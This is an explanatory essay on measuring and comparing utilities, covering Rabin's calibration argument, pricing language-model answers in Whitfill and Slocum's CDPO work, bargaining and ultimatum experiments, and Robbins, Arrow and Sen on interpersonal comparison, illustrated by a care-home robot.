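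The prices a person puts on two gambles can even rank them in the opposite order from her choices. Offered a 90% chance of $4 or a 10% chance of $40, she may choose the likelier prize but ask more money for the other gamble. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, call this pattern an iconic puzzle in decision theory. A robot that relied on her prices would give her the gamble she had turned down.

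### Small stakes and large ones

Even if these problems were solved and a laboratory produced a perfect curve for bets of a few dollars, we might still learn little from it about what money does for the person. The economist Matthew Rabin published the argument for this in 2000.

Suppose a woman would refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, however rich or poor she was. Gaining $110 must add no more to her utility than losing $100 would take away, so the gained dollars are worth on average at most 10/11 as much to her as the lost ones. If each further dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. Since she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least the same proportion with every further $210. After she gains $2,100, a dollar is worth at most 39% of what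 it is worth to her now, and after $10,500 it is worth less than 1%.

Now count utility in units of what her next dollar is worth today. However much she wins, she gains at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

In the other direction, dollars become at least a tenth more valuable with every $210 she loses. Losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, therefore costs her at least

210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402

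So she should refuse a coin toss between losing $1,680 and winning a billion dollars. Rabin's own, finer calculation lowers the loss to $1,000. Hardly anyone would refuse such a bet, though refusing the small bet seems ordinary.

The conclusion is strange even over a modest range of wealth, which matters because one can object that nobody has observed her refusing the small bet at every level. If she would refuse it at any wealth between $10,000 and $20,000, an extra dollar is worth about a hundredth as much to her at $20,000 as at $10,000. More plausibly, her refusal has little to do with what the money would buy, and she may just dislike losing.

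The Harvard and Stanford curves bend over a range of cents. On Bernoulli's formula, the twenty-fifth cent is worth 99.98% as much as the first to a student who owns $1,000, so his curve should look almost straight. The bends must come mostly from something else, such as the pleasure of winning at dice. An economist can account for this by defining utility over gains and losses instead of total wealth, and the Stanford students' choices would still fit expected utility theory. But a robot's designer can't find out how much good $1,000 would do Ana by extending a curve based on bets involving nickels.

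The argument gives some support for using prices. If we consider only what money buys, each dollar in a small sum is worth nearly the same to the same person.

### What people say they would pay

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a stated improvement. It measures utility if her utility is quasi-linear, which means that it equals v(outcome) + m, where m is the money she has left. The most she would pay to move from outcome x to outcome y is then v(y) − v(x). Ana's $6 and $4 are then differences in utility, and her attitude to risk can't distort them because they don't involve gambles.

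Asking people what they would pay for something costs less than selling it to them, but people can name sums they would never hand over. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis made this objection in 1942 to an experiment on imaginary purchases, and demanded "actual reactions to actual stimuli". Economists call the gap between stated and actual payment hypothetical bias.

How much this matters depends on whether people exaggerate all their prices by the same proportion. If Ana doubles every price she names, her price for the half-hour is still two-thirds of her price for the hour. If she doubles only the price of the hour, perhaps to show the staff how much she likes the robot, the proportion drops to a third. Even a very small average gap between stated and actual payments can't rule out such uneven exaggeration.

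### Pricing a language model's answers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked people to price language models' answers. Developers usually train these models on rankings of two answers to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such rankings aren't always enough to identify the best model.

Their proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one model gives the safer answer to a medical question and the other gives the better-spelled answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about medicine and the other, who sells greeting cards, cares more about spelling. Because their rankings are identical, any training method that uses only the rankings must select the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

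The proof is sound, but it covers only rankings of answers to the same prompt. Asking each developer whether she would rather fix the medical answer or the spelling would tell the developers apart, and that is also a ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived an interval scale from rankings alone, because they ranked gambles. The proof's rankings lack a comparison across prompts. Prices are one way to make that comparison, and Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest another, choices between lotteries.

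The usual methods do produce numbers. They use the same formula that Hendrycks and colleagues used for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model, which infers how much better an answer is from how reliably people pick it. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people will almost always pick an answer without a spelling mistake over one with a mistake, and an answer without dangerous medical advice over one with it, so the formula treats the two improvements as equal. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so they don't show how often people prefer one to the other. Prompts also conflict in practice. When the researchers followed 100 test examples through an ordinary training run, 27% ended up worse than they started.

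Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers price more than 25,000 pairs of answers for their dataset, CardinalPrefs. The labellers were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour. The instructions defined the price as the most a labeller would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The labellers didn't actually pay, which Whitfill and Slocum justify by citing a meta-analysis for the claim that stated and actual prices do not differ greatly. For some pairs, the labellers compared the improvement with a reference improvement worth 1 instead of naming a sum of money, and the published data mix both kinds. Pricing took roughly 6% to 10% longer than ranking.

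Training then looks for scores r that make this quantity small, summed over all pairs:

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − price)²

If a labeller offers $5 for an improvement and the model scores it at 2, the error is 9.

The prices seem to carry information. Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on prices and another on rankings, then tested how well each predicted prices that neither had seen. The average squared error of the model trained on prices was 55.92% lower, and training on prices shouldn't have helped if they were mere noise. But that model was trained to predict prices, so its advantage doesn't show that prices measure the value of an answer.

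Their example of a high price is less reassuring than they think. The labeller offered 6.34 for a proper list of data structures over an answer that read only "#NAME?". Spreadsheets display this when they can't interpret a formula, so the labeller may have been pricing a damaged file. The low-priced pair, at 0.13, was two adequate explanations of "nuclear family".

### Did the prices improve the models?

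Whitfill and Slocum compared two versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model directly from pairs of answers. Standard DPO uses rankings, while their version, CDPO, uses prices.

In the most informative experiment, labellers ranked and priced answers to three prompts and also said which of two whole models they preferred. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both methods were counted as right when a labeller liked the models equally. The experiment tests the prices against a judgment that isn't a price. It may slightly overstate how well they match that judgment, since a labeller who has just priced three answers can pick a model by adding up the prices.

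A second experiment replaced people with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. CDPO used the exact size of every difference in score, while DPO used only which answer scored higher, and CDPO's average score was 50% higher. This shows how useful perfect prices would be, but the prices people give are far from perfect.

The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
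|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO gets no more answers right overall, but it does better on the expensive ones and worse on style. The sizes of these differences are harder to trust. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but that is a rise of 2.1 percentage points from a very low base, and they give no margins of error for this table. The two methods performed almost equally well on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

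The results also depended heavily on a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. With a looser limit, CDPO's price-weighted score was 75.6% against DPO's 47.2%. With a tighter one, the scores were 28.2% and 22.8%, both far worse than guessing. CDPO led each time, but its lead ranged from about 4 points to 28, so no single figure captures how much prices help.

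### Is a dollar always worth the same?

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, training on prices always finds the best available model. The proof assumes that utility is linear in money, which Bernoulli denied. This assumption causes little error for the ordinary pairs in their data. If a labeller has $10,000 and Bernoulli's utility function, an improvement she would pay $6 for is worth 2.0003 times as much to her as one she would pay $3 for. If her utility were linear, it would be worth exactly twice as much.

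The assumption fails where the stakes are high. For the same labeller, an improvement that adds Δ to her utility has a price of

10,000 × (1 − e^(−Δ))

She would pay about $3,900 for an improvement worth 0.5 and about $6,300, less than twice as much, for one worth 1. She can't offer more than she owns, however important the improvement is. Prices therefore understate the most serious differences, such as the dangerous medical error that is the paper's leading example. Labellers who spend imaginary money don't face this limit, but then it is unclear what their dollar amounts measure.

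Rich and poor labellers would also name different prices for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the prices are spread. They say this loses nothing, because multiplying a utility function by a constant changes no choices. That is true of one person's function, but they divide five people's prices by five different numbers and then fit a single function to all of them, which can change which model comes out best. For example, a labeller who got the more serious prompts would have his prices shrunk as a result.

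Whitfill and Slocum interpret the utility function as the developer's, and say explicitly that they are not combining preferences across people. On this view, the five labellers are imperfect instruments for measuring one preference, and rescaling their answers is like converting thermometer readings to the same units. But the instructions were worded in terms of what "you", the labeller, would be happy to spend, which fits this interpretation awkwardly. The labellers' bonuses also depended on agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the usual price instead of naming their own. On a separate set of shared examples, they agreed only about 67% of the time.

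A care home could use the same method. Five members of staff would price the robot's possible afternoons, and the robot would learn from those prices how much the home values an hour for Ana and an hour for Ben. The robot could then maximise expected utility on an interval scale, but the utility would be the home's. It would reflect Ana's and Ben's own utilities only as far as the staff considered them when setting the prices.

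## Are the money payoffs in a game experiment the players' utilities?

The students who rolled dice and the labellers who priced answers each decided alone, but in a game the result also depends on other people's choices. Game theory defines the payoffs as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so they already include everything a player cares about. Experimenters can't pay people in utility, so they pay them money, which is easy to confuse with utility.

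### A prisoner's dilemma in euros

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, presents the usual version, with two prisoners in separate cells. If one testifies and the other stays silent, the one who testifies goes free and the other gets four years in jail. If both stay silent, they get one year each, and if both testify, they get three each. Kuipers writes the years as negative numbers and labels them the prisoners' "utility values".

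Adding 4 to each number and paying the result in euros gives a version that a laboratory can run. These are one player's earnings, with the other player's in brackets:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | €3 (€3) | €0 (€4) |
| Defect | €4 (€0) | €1 (€1) |

Defecting earns a player €1 more whatever the other player does. If both players care only about their own earnings, they both defect and get €1 each, although they could have had €3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own choice.

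Now suppose that a player values each euro the other player earns half as much as a euro of her own. Her utilities are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Defect | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

Cooperating is now better for her whatever the other player does, so she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the euro payoffs on the instruction sheet haven't changed. Cooperating costs her €1 and gives the other player €3, so anyone who values another person's euro at more than a third of her own will prefer to cooperate. An experimenter who treats the euros as utilities will mistake her preferred choice for an error.

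The one-half describes this player's preferences about dividing money. It doesn't compare her utility with the other player's, and she might have the same preference without any idea of how much he enjoys a euro.

### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests to a responder how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should keep nearly everything.

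Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, began a large literature on this game. Their proposers offered about 35% of the money on average. Almost all later studies also contradict the prediction. Proposers offer substantial sums, often as much as half, and responders typically turn down small ones. *Ultimatum game* describes a run of 15 games with 100 points to divide. The average offer was 39 points, 73% of proposers offered 40 or 50, and one responder refused 40. According to the same notes, people mostly refuse offers below 30%. These results are typical, though 15 games played for points would prove little by themselves.

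Some people conclude that the responders are irrational, since they leave money on the table. Others conclude that money isn't their utility. Suppose that a responder loses half a unit of utility for every euro by which the proposer ends up ahead of her. If he offers her €20 out of €100, he is €60 ahead:

Accept: 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10

Refuse: 0

She is better off refusing, and she will refuse anything under €25. Even a proposer who isn't generous might offer her €35 if he suspects this, because a lower offer might leave him with nothing. We can therefore learn less about people's utilities from their offers than from their refusals.

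It is hard to believe that most responders fail to notice they are giving up money, so the second explanation seems better. A possibility between the two is that responders refuse out of habit. In everyday life, someone who accepts bad offers tends to get more of them, so a responder may be used to refusing and do the same in the laboratory, where it doesn't benefit her.

The problem with the second explanation is that utilities chosen after watching someone play can fit anything she does, just as redescribing outcomes could save the independence axiom from any counterexample. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, complain that this has caused considerable confusion, and insist that a theory must use quantities measurable independently of the behaviour it predicts. Experimenters can fix the utilities in advance in two ways.

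### Tokens and tickets

The economist Vernon Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, proposed the first, which he named induced value. Instead of finding out what a player already values, the experimenter gives her something worthless and promises to buy it back. Suppose he pays €2 for a red token and €1 for a blue one. A player who wants more money should swap a red token for three blue ones but not for one, whatever money means to her. In general, if she receives M(x, y) euros for x red and y blue tokens, and u is her utility for money, then a red token is worth this many blue ones to her:

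(u′ × ∂M/∂x) / (u′ × ∂M/∂y) = (∂M/∂x) / (∂M/∂y) = 2

Here u′ is the utility she gets from one more euro. It cancels, so the experimenter knows how she ranks any two piles of tokens without measuring her utility for money.

The method works only if the player understands how her choices affect her earnings, and if the earnings are large enough to outweigh boredom and effort. It also assumes that she cares only about her own money, which the way people play the ultimatum game gives us reason to doubt. This problem matters less in the market experiments Smith mainly had in mind, where the experimenter can keep each trader's earnings secret from the others.

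Besides, u′ cancels only when the outcomes are certain. Whether she prefers one red token to a coin toss between two and none depends on the curvature of her utility for money. So induced value gives the experimenter only an ordinal scale, which isn't enough when players have to choose before they know what the others will do.

The second method is to pay people in lottery tickets. Each ticket gives a player a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. If the prize has a utility of 1 for her and nothing has a utility of 0, then

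u(n tickets) = (n/100) × 1 + (1 − n/100) × 0 = n/100

Even if she is very cautious about money, 40 tickets are worth exactly twice as much to her as 20. A coin toss between 80 tickets and none gives her a 40% chance of the prize, so she should like it exactly as much as 40 tickets for certain. According to Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, this doesn't require all the axioms of expected utility, only that she prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one and treats a chance of a chance as equivalent to the overall chance.

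Tickets are only meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk. A player who resents the other player's larger prize will resent it just as much when tickets decide who wins.

### Bargaining over tickets

Lottery tickets were useful for testing a theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. In Nash's model, two people can have any available outcome they both agree to. If they don't agree, they get a fallback, with utilities d₁ and d₂. Nash's solution is the outcome, no worse than the fallback for either person, at which this product is largest:

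(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

He proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

- no other available outcome is better for one person without being worse for the other;
- two people in identical positions get equal utilities;
- removing outcomes that they wouldn't have agreed on changes nothing;
- changing the zero or the unit of either person's utilities changes nothing.

Because of the last condition, the solution needs no comparison between persons. Suppose two people divide 100 tickets, each hoping to win a prize of her own, and get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first gets a share p, the product is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Tripling the second person's utilities makes it 3p(1 − p), which is still largest at one half. It makes no difference whose prize is bigger or who would enjoy it more. (Some theorists also use the product as a rule for social choice, but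 here it is a prediction about what bargainers will do.)

Roth and Malouf describe an early test from 1975, in which Nydegger and Owen treated money as utility without measuring the players' utilities. Ten pairs of students divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally, as Nash's solution predicts. Another ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth 1 cent to one student and 2 cents to the other. Nash's solution gives them 30 chips each, or 30 cents and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead agreed on 40 chips and 20, so each student got 40 cents. But the students bargained face to face over small change, so they may have cared more about seeming fair than about the money.

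Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, replaced the money with lottery tickets. Their players sat at separate computer terminals, didn't know who their opponents were, and typed messages and proposals to each other. Eleven pairs knew both players' prizes, while in eight pairs each player knew only her own. Everyone played four games against different opponents. The last two columns show how many more tickets player 1 got than player 2, on average:

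| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Most tickets for player 2 | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's solution predicts a difference of 0 in every row. Equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50 in the last two rows, because 75 tickets for $1.25 and 25 tickets for $3.75 are each worth about 94 cents. Players who knew both prizes moved only part of the way from Nash's prediction towards equal expected winnings, and how far they moved varied a good deal between pairs. In the third game, they agreed on average to split the tickets about 67 to 33.

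Learning the other player's prize doesn't change what a ticket is worth on the scale from 0 to 1. So any theory that uses only the players' utilities, as Nash's does, must predict the same agreements whether or not they know each other's prizes. The informed players compared themselves with each other in dollars, which they could see, rather than in utilities.

### What the players were comparing

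Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, review two experiments that followed this one. In the first, the experimenters stated the prizes in chips. When each player knew how many chips the other could win but not what the chips were worth, the players divided the tickets about equally, even when one prize had many more chips. A difference in chips didn't seem to bother them the way a difference in dollars did.

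The second experiment was by Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*. One player could win $20 and the other $5, and the experimenters varied which of them knew both prizes. The shift towards equal winnings depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew. If it came from sympathy, it should have depended on whether the $20 player knew, since only that player had something to give away. More likely, the $5 player used the difference in prizes as a reason to demand more, perhaps because she resented it or just expected the other player to give way. Roth and Schoumaker suspect that such expectations are the missing factor.

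Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment makes it doubtful that the results from players who knew only their own prizes support Nash's solution. Players divided chips worth a cent or a few cents each, and in some games player 1 had to give up two chips for player 2 to gain one. Nash's solution for those games is 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth divided them almost equally, with an average difference of 2 to 7 chips instead of 37.5. They seem to have preferred an equal split of whatever they could see, which in the earlier games happened to be Nash's solution too. They didn't insist on equality when it would have wasted tickets, though. In another game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and 17 of 19 pairs took both maximums.

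Someone could still defend Nash's solution by saying that the informed players disliked unequal winnings, so their tickets weren't their utilities. Roth and Malouf rule this out by defining a player's utility for her own lottery without regard to her opponent's, and attributing any effect of the negotiations to the bargaining itself. They are right that the utilities have to be fixed before the bargaining, but those utilities can still take the opponent's lottery into account. An experimenter could have each player choose between ways of dividing the tickets without bargaining, and use those choices to measure how much she minds getting less than her opponent.

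### Do tickets make people neutral to risk?

Experimenters have also tested whether people treat lottery tickets as the theory says they should. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995), in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group in tickets and another in money. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, used a simpler design and found that tickets moved people significantly towards risk neutrality.

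Oechssler and Sofianos then tried the method on 119 people in Heidelberg, with a prize of €5. In one task, each person picked one of four coin tosses:

| | Tickets for heads | Tickets for tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Toss 2 | 52 | 28 | 40 |
| Toss 3 | 72 | 16 | 44 |
| Toss 4 | 84 | 0 | 42 |

Anyone who wants the prize should pick toss 3, because it gives the best chance of winning. Only 34% did, compared with the 25% expected from random picking, and 58% chose one of the two safer tosses. In a second task, a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, 17% answered as a risk-neutral person would. Of the 110 people who completed both tasks consistently, 11 were risk-neutral in both. Participants' answers to the second task didn't differ significantly from those of 947 people who had done it for money in the same laboratory.

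The low stakes may explain some of this, since people may not have bothered to work out the averages. Picking toss 3 instead of toss 1 raises the chance of winning €5 by six percentage points, which is worth 30 cents, and another coin toss decided whether this task would count. In the later journal version (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021), still fewer than half of the participants were risk neutral, but there was modest evidence of a slight shift toward neutrality. So tickets probably make people only a little more risk neutral at best.

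This doesn't undermine Roth and Malouf's main result, because they paid both groups in the same tickets and varied only the information. But if people treat tickets much as they treat money, an experimenter can't assume that 50 tickets are worth exactly twice as much to a player as 25, so the tickets don't provide the interval scale they were supposed to.

### Can anyone trust a robot that maximises utility?

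Kuipers draws a lesson for robots from games like the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that agents who each maximise their own utility exploit anyone who makes himself vulnerable, which destroys the trust people need to cooperate. He also uses the public goods game, in which players put money into a pool that grows and is then divided equally. Suppose four players have €10 each and the pool doubles. If they all put in everything, each gets €20. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each euro she puts in, so if all of them care only about their own money, nobody puts in anything and they all keep €10.

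The obvious reply is that the utilities are at fault, not the maximising. A robot that valued everyone's euros equally would put all its money into the pool, because each euro becomes two, and it would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Kuipers largely grants this. He says a utility function could in principle include a dislike of inequality or the welfare of everyone, but such functions are hard to implement, and in practice an agent's utility is usually its own expected reward. In *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (2016), he adds that AI researchers seldom seriously propose defining utility by everyone's welfare. This is less true now, at least in driving, where the collective cost in Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner weights other people's risk equally with the car's own.

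A robot designed to do the best for everyone can still be hard to trust. The 2016 paper discusses a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man who came in for a colonoscopy. Kuipers argues that if doctors did this, people would hear of it and stay away, and more of them would die of undetected cancers. Even a utilitarian sum would then favor sparing the healthy man. This is a good answer unless the surgeon can keep the killing secret. Similarly, a care robot that has promised to visit Ben might break its promise whenever Ana would get slightly more out of the visit, unless its designer remembered to include the effect on Ben's trust.

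Kuipers would rather have robots act on rules and remembered cases, especially when they must act fast, and use utilitarian reasoning afterwards to judge how well they did. In the care home, that judgment would still require weighing Ana's utility against Ben's. A designer can easily make a robot count another player's euro as much as its own, because both are euros, but she can't learn from tokens or tickets how to make it count Ben's good as much as Ana's.

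## What goes wrong when two people's utilities are added?

A robot can add Ana's euros to Ben's because a euro is the same unit whoever holds it. The utilities that the staff measured with gambles have no such unit in common. Here they are again, with a total for each option:

| | Option A (Ana's hour) | Option C (split) | Option B (Ben's hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
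| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The split hour has the highest total, so a robot that maximises the utilitarian sum gives each resident half an hour. This seems reasonable, but it happens only because the member of staff gave each resident's favourite option a 1. She could just as well have given Ben's a 10. His numbers would then be 0, 7 and 10. None of his choices would change, but the totals would:

A: 1 + 0 = 1

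C: 0.6 + 7 = 7.6

B: 0 + 10 = 10

Now Ben gets the whole hour. If she had multiplied Ana's numbers by ten instead, the totals would be 10 for A, 6.7 for C and 1 for B, and Ana would get it. All three sets of numbers fit the same choices by Ana and Ben, so the robot can't tell from those choices which set to use.

Moving a zero point does no harm. If we add 100 to each of Ben's original numbers, the totals become 101, 101.3 and 101, and the robot still splits the hour. In general, if we rescale each person's utility uᵢ to aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, the difference between the totals for options x and y becomes

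Σ aᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))

The bᵢ cancel as long as the same people are there whichever option the robot takes, but the aᵢ remain. A sum of utilities is therefore meaningful only if one unit is the same amount for everyone. In the first table, one unit is the difference between a whole hour with the robot and no visit. By adding up the columns, we assumed that this difference is as large for Ben as for Ana.

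### Robbins's argument

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known argument that nobody can check such an assumption. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) discusses a popular case for taxing the rich to help the poor. It holds that, by the law of diminishing marginal utility, a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total utility, provided production doesn't fall. A care home could reason about visits in the same way. If Ben has had five visitors this week and Ana none, an hour of the robot's time should do more good with Ana.

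Robbins accepts the law but not the conclusion, because the law compares Ben's sixth visit only with his own first visit, not with Ana's first.

If two members of staff disagree about whether Ana prefers comedies to card games, they can ask her or watch what she picks. Robbins argues that no such test could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than another gets from £2,000. Each person might claim to get more, neither can look into the other's mind, and testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". The same objection would apply to Cloos's robot, which reads vital signs. Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who says that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower caste do. We might find this hateful, Robbins writes, but we couldn't show that it was wrong or that our own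 view was right.

Jevons had made a similar point in 1871, in a passage that *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) quotes at length. He wrote that, for all we know, one mind is a thousand times as sensitive as another, but if all its feelings were larger in the same proportion, nobody would ever find out. Likewise, Ben's choices stayed the same when we multiplied his numbers by ten.

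Robbins did not deny that people compare satisfactions every day, or that they have good reasons to. He says Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. He thought this assumption convenient and firmly believed that societies built on any other were unstable, but he objected to economists presenting it as a scientific finding. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a later comment, from 1938, in which he called his own politics "provisional utilitarianism" and said the assumption of equality had a justification "more ethical than scientific". The article's publisher promotes the Austrian school of economics, which does want to ban such comparisons, so it had little reason to make Robbins sound more moderate than he was.

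Robbins argued that no evidence could settle comparisons between people's utilities. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, writes that Robbins called such comparisons meaningless, which is a common reading but not what he argued. A designer can accept Robbins's argument and still add Ana's utilities to Ben's, if she admits that she has made an ethical assumption. She would still have to decide what to assume. Assuming that Ana and Ben have equal capacities for satisfaction wouldn't tell her whether an hour with the robot means as much to Ben as to Ana, because people with equal capacities can enjoy different things.

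### Nothing outside that both can measure

In *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa present the objection as a problem of measurement. They say there is no "outside thing" that both people can measure. According to *This Week's Citation Classic*, the book was the basic primer in its subject for at least two decades.

If one thermometer is marked in Celsius and another in an unknown scale, we can work out how to convert their readings by dipping both in melting ice and then in boiling water, because we know that each is the same temperature for both thermometers. We can't use an hour with the robot to convert between Ana's and Ben's utilities in the same way. Each of them can give the hour a number, but we don't know that it is equally good for both residents, which is what we were trying to find out. Money has the same problem. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with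 approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that schemes that use money as a stand-in for utility favour the rich, who tend to get less out of each dollar and can outbid everyone else.

### Choosing without comparisons

Someone persuaded by these arguments might tell the robot to use only the residents' own rankings, as an election does. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Edith have to share the common room, and rank three activities like this:

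- Ana: film, cards, music
- Ben: cards, music, film
- Edith: music, film, cards

Ana and Edith prefer the film to cards, Ana and Ben prefer cards to music, and Ben and Edith prefer music to the film. Whatever the robot chooses, a majority would rather have something else. Roberts traces this paradox to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

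- the rule gives a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the individuals' rankings are;
- its ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees;
- nobody is a dictator, whose preferences prevail whatever the others want.

When there are at least three options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

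The standard gamble gives the robot more than rankings, so one might hope that Ana's 0.6 and Ben's 0.7 would help. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that they don't, unless the robot may also compare the two scales. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof. By Arrow's second condition, the robot has to rank A against C from the residents' utilities for A and C alone. This leaves Ana with two numbers, 1 and 0.6. If her zero and unit are arbitrary, we can turn these into 1 and 0, or into 1 and 0.99, or into any other two numbers in the same order. So they carry no information beyond the fact that she prefers A. Her 0.6 meant something only because it located C between A and B, and the robot may not look at B. (Some of the proposed common scales give up this condition and use the other options to fix the unit.)

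### What each assumption permits

Sen's work made it possible to ask the question in reverse, by first stating which comparisons the robot may use and then finding out which rules are left:

| The robot may assume | A claim it can then use | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Ana prefers A to C | One person dictates |
| Intervals, but no comparisons | Ana's first half-hour adds more than her second | One person dictates |
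| Comparable units | Ben gains more from the hour than Ana loses | Add up utilities |
| Comparable levels | Ben without a visit is worse off than Ana without one | Go by the person in a chosen position, such as the worst off |
| Comparable units and levels | Both of the above | Add up utilities, or put the worst off first |

The results in the table assume Arrow's other conditions, and the rules for comparable units or levels must also treat people alike. Otherwise, comparable units would also allow sums in which some people count for more than others. The last result requires at least three people and a few more conditions, including that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it.

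Suppose the staff can compare levels but not units. They know that Ben, who is often in pain, is worse off after a whole hour with the robot than Ana is after none. A robot that gives priority to the worst-off person then gives Ben the whole hour, even if his second half-hour does him almost no good and Ana would have loved it, because the robot has no information about the size of each person's gain.

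If the staff can compare units of utility but not levels, the robot can add the residents' utilities but can't give extra weight to the worse-off resident, because it can't identify which resident that is. Gips's formula, which gives people more weight the worse off they are, requires comparing levels as well as units.

Even with both kinds of comparison, a rule can't express some attitudes to inequality. In Roberts's two-person example, a rule treats utilities of 8 and 14 as exactly as good as 10 each. Doubling everyone's unit and then lowering everyone's zero by 10 only changes the scale, so the rule must also treat 6 and 18 as exactly as good as 10 each. The rule therefore can't tolerate small inequalities while objecting more strongly to larger ones. To do that, the robot would need a fixed standard in addition to comparisons between people.

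Gips's worry about a third resident comes up here too. Suppose the robot can take Ana to the garden, but Ben would then miss his music and Edith her card game. The staff judge that Ana would gain more than Ben would lose, and that Ben would lose more than Edith. They can't tell from these judgments whether Ana's gain exceeds the two losses combined. Roberts shows how further options can help. If a slice of cake on top of his music would be worth as much to Ben as the card game is to Edith, the staff can ask whether Ana's gain is larger than the difference, for Ben, between having both music and cake and having neither. This again compares only two people, and the answer shows whether Ana's gain exceeds the combined losses. With enough options of this kind, comparisons of gains and losses are enough to construct a common unit.

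Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government*, apply this theory to an AI system that would set things like tax rates. They call the system aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise expected social welfare, now and in the future, with later welfare counting for somewhat less. Welfare at each moment is an average of people's utilities,

W = ((1/N) Σ uᵢ^q)^(1/q)

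where N is the number of people. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average, so it ranks outcomes as the utilitarian sum does. As q falls towards minus infinity, W approaches the utility of the worst-off person. Which values of q are open to the designer depends mainly on what she may assume about comparability.

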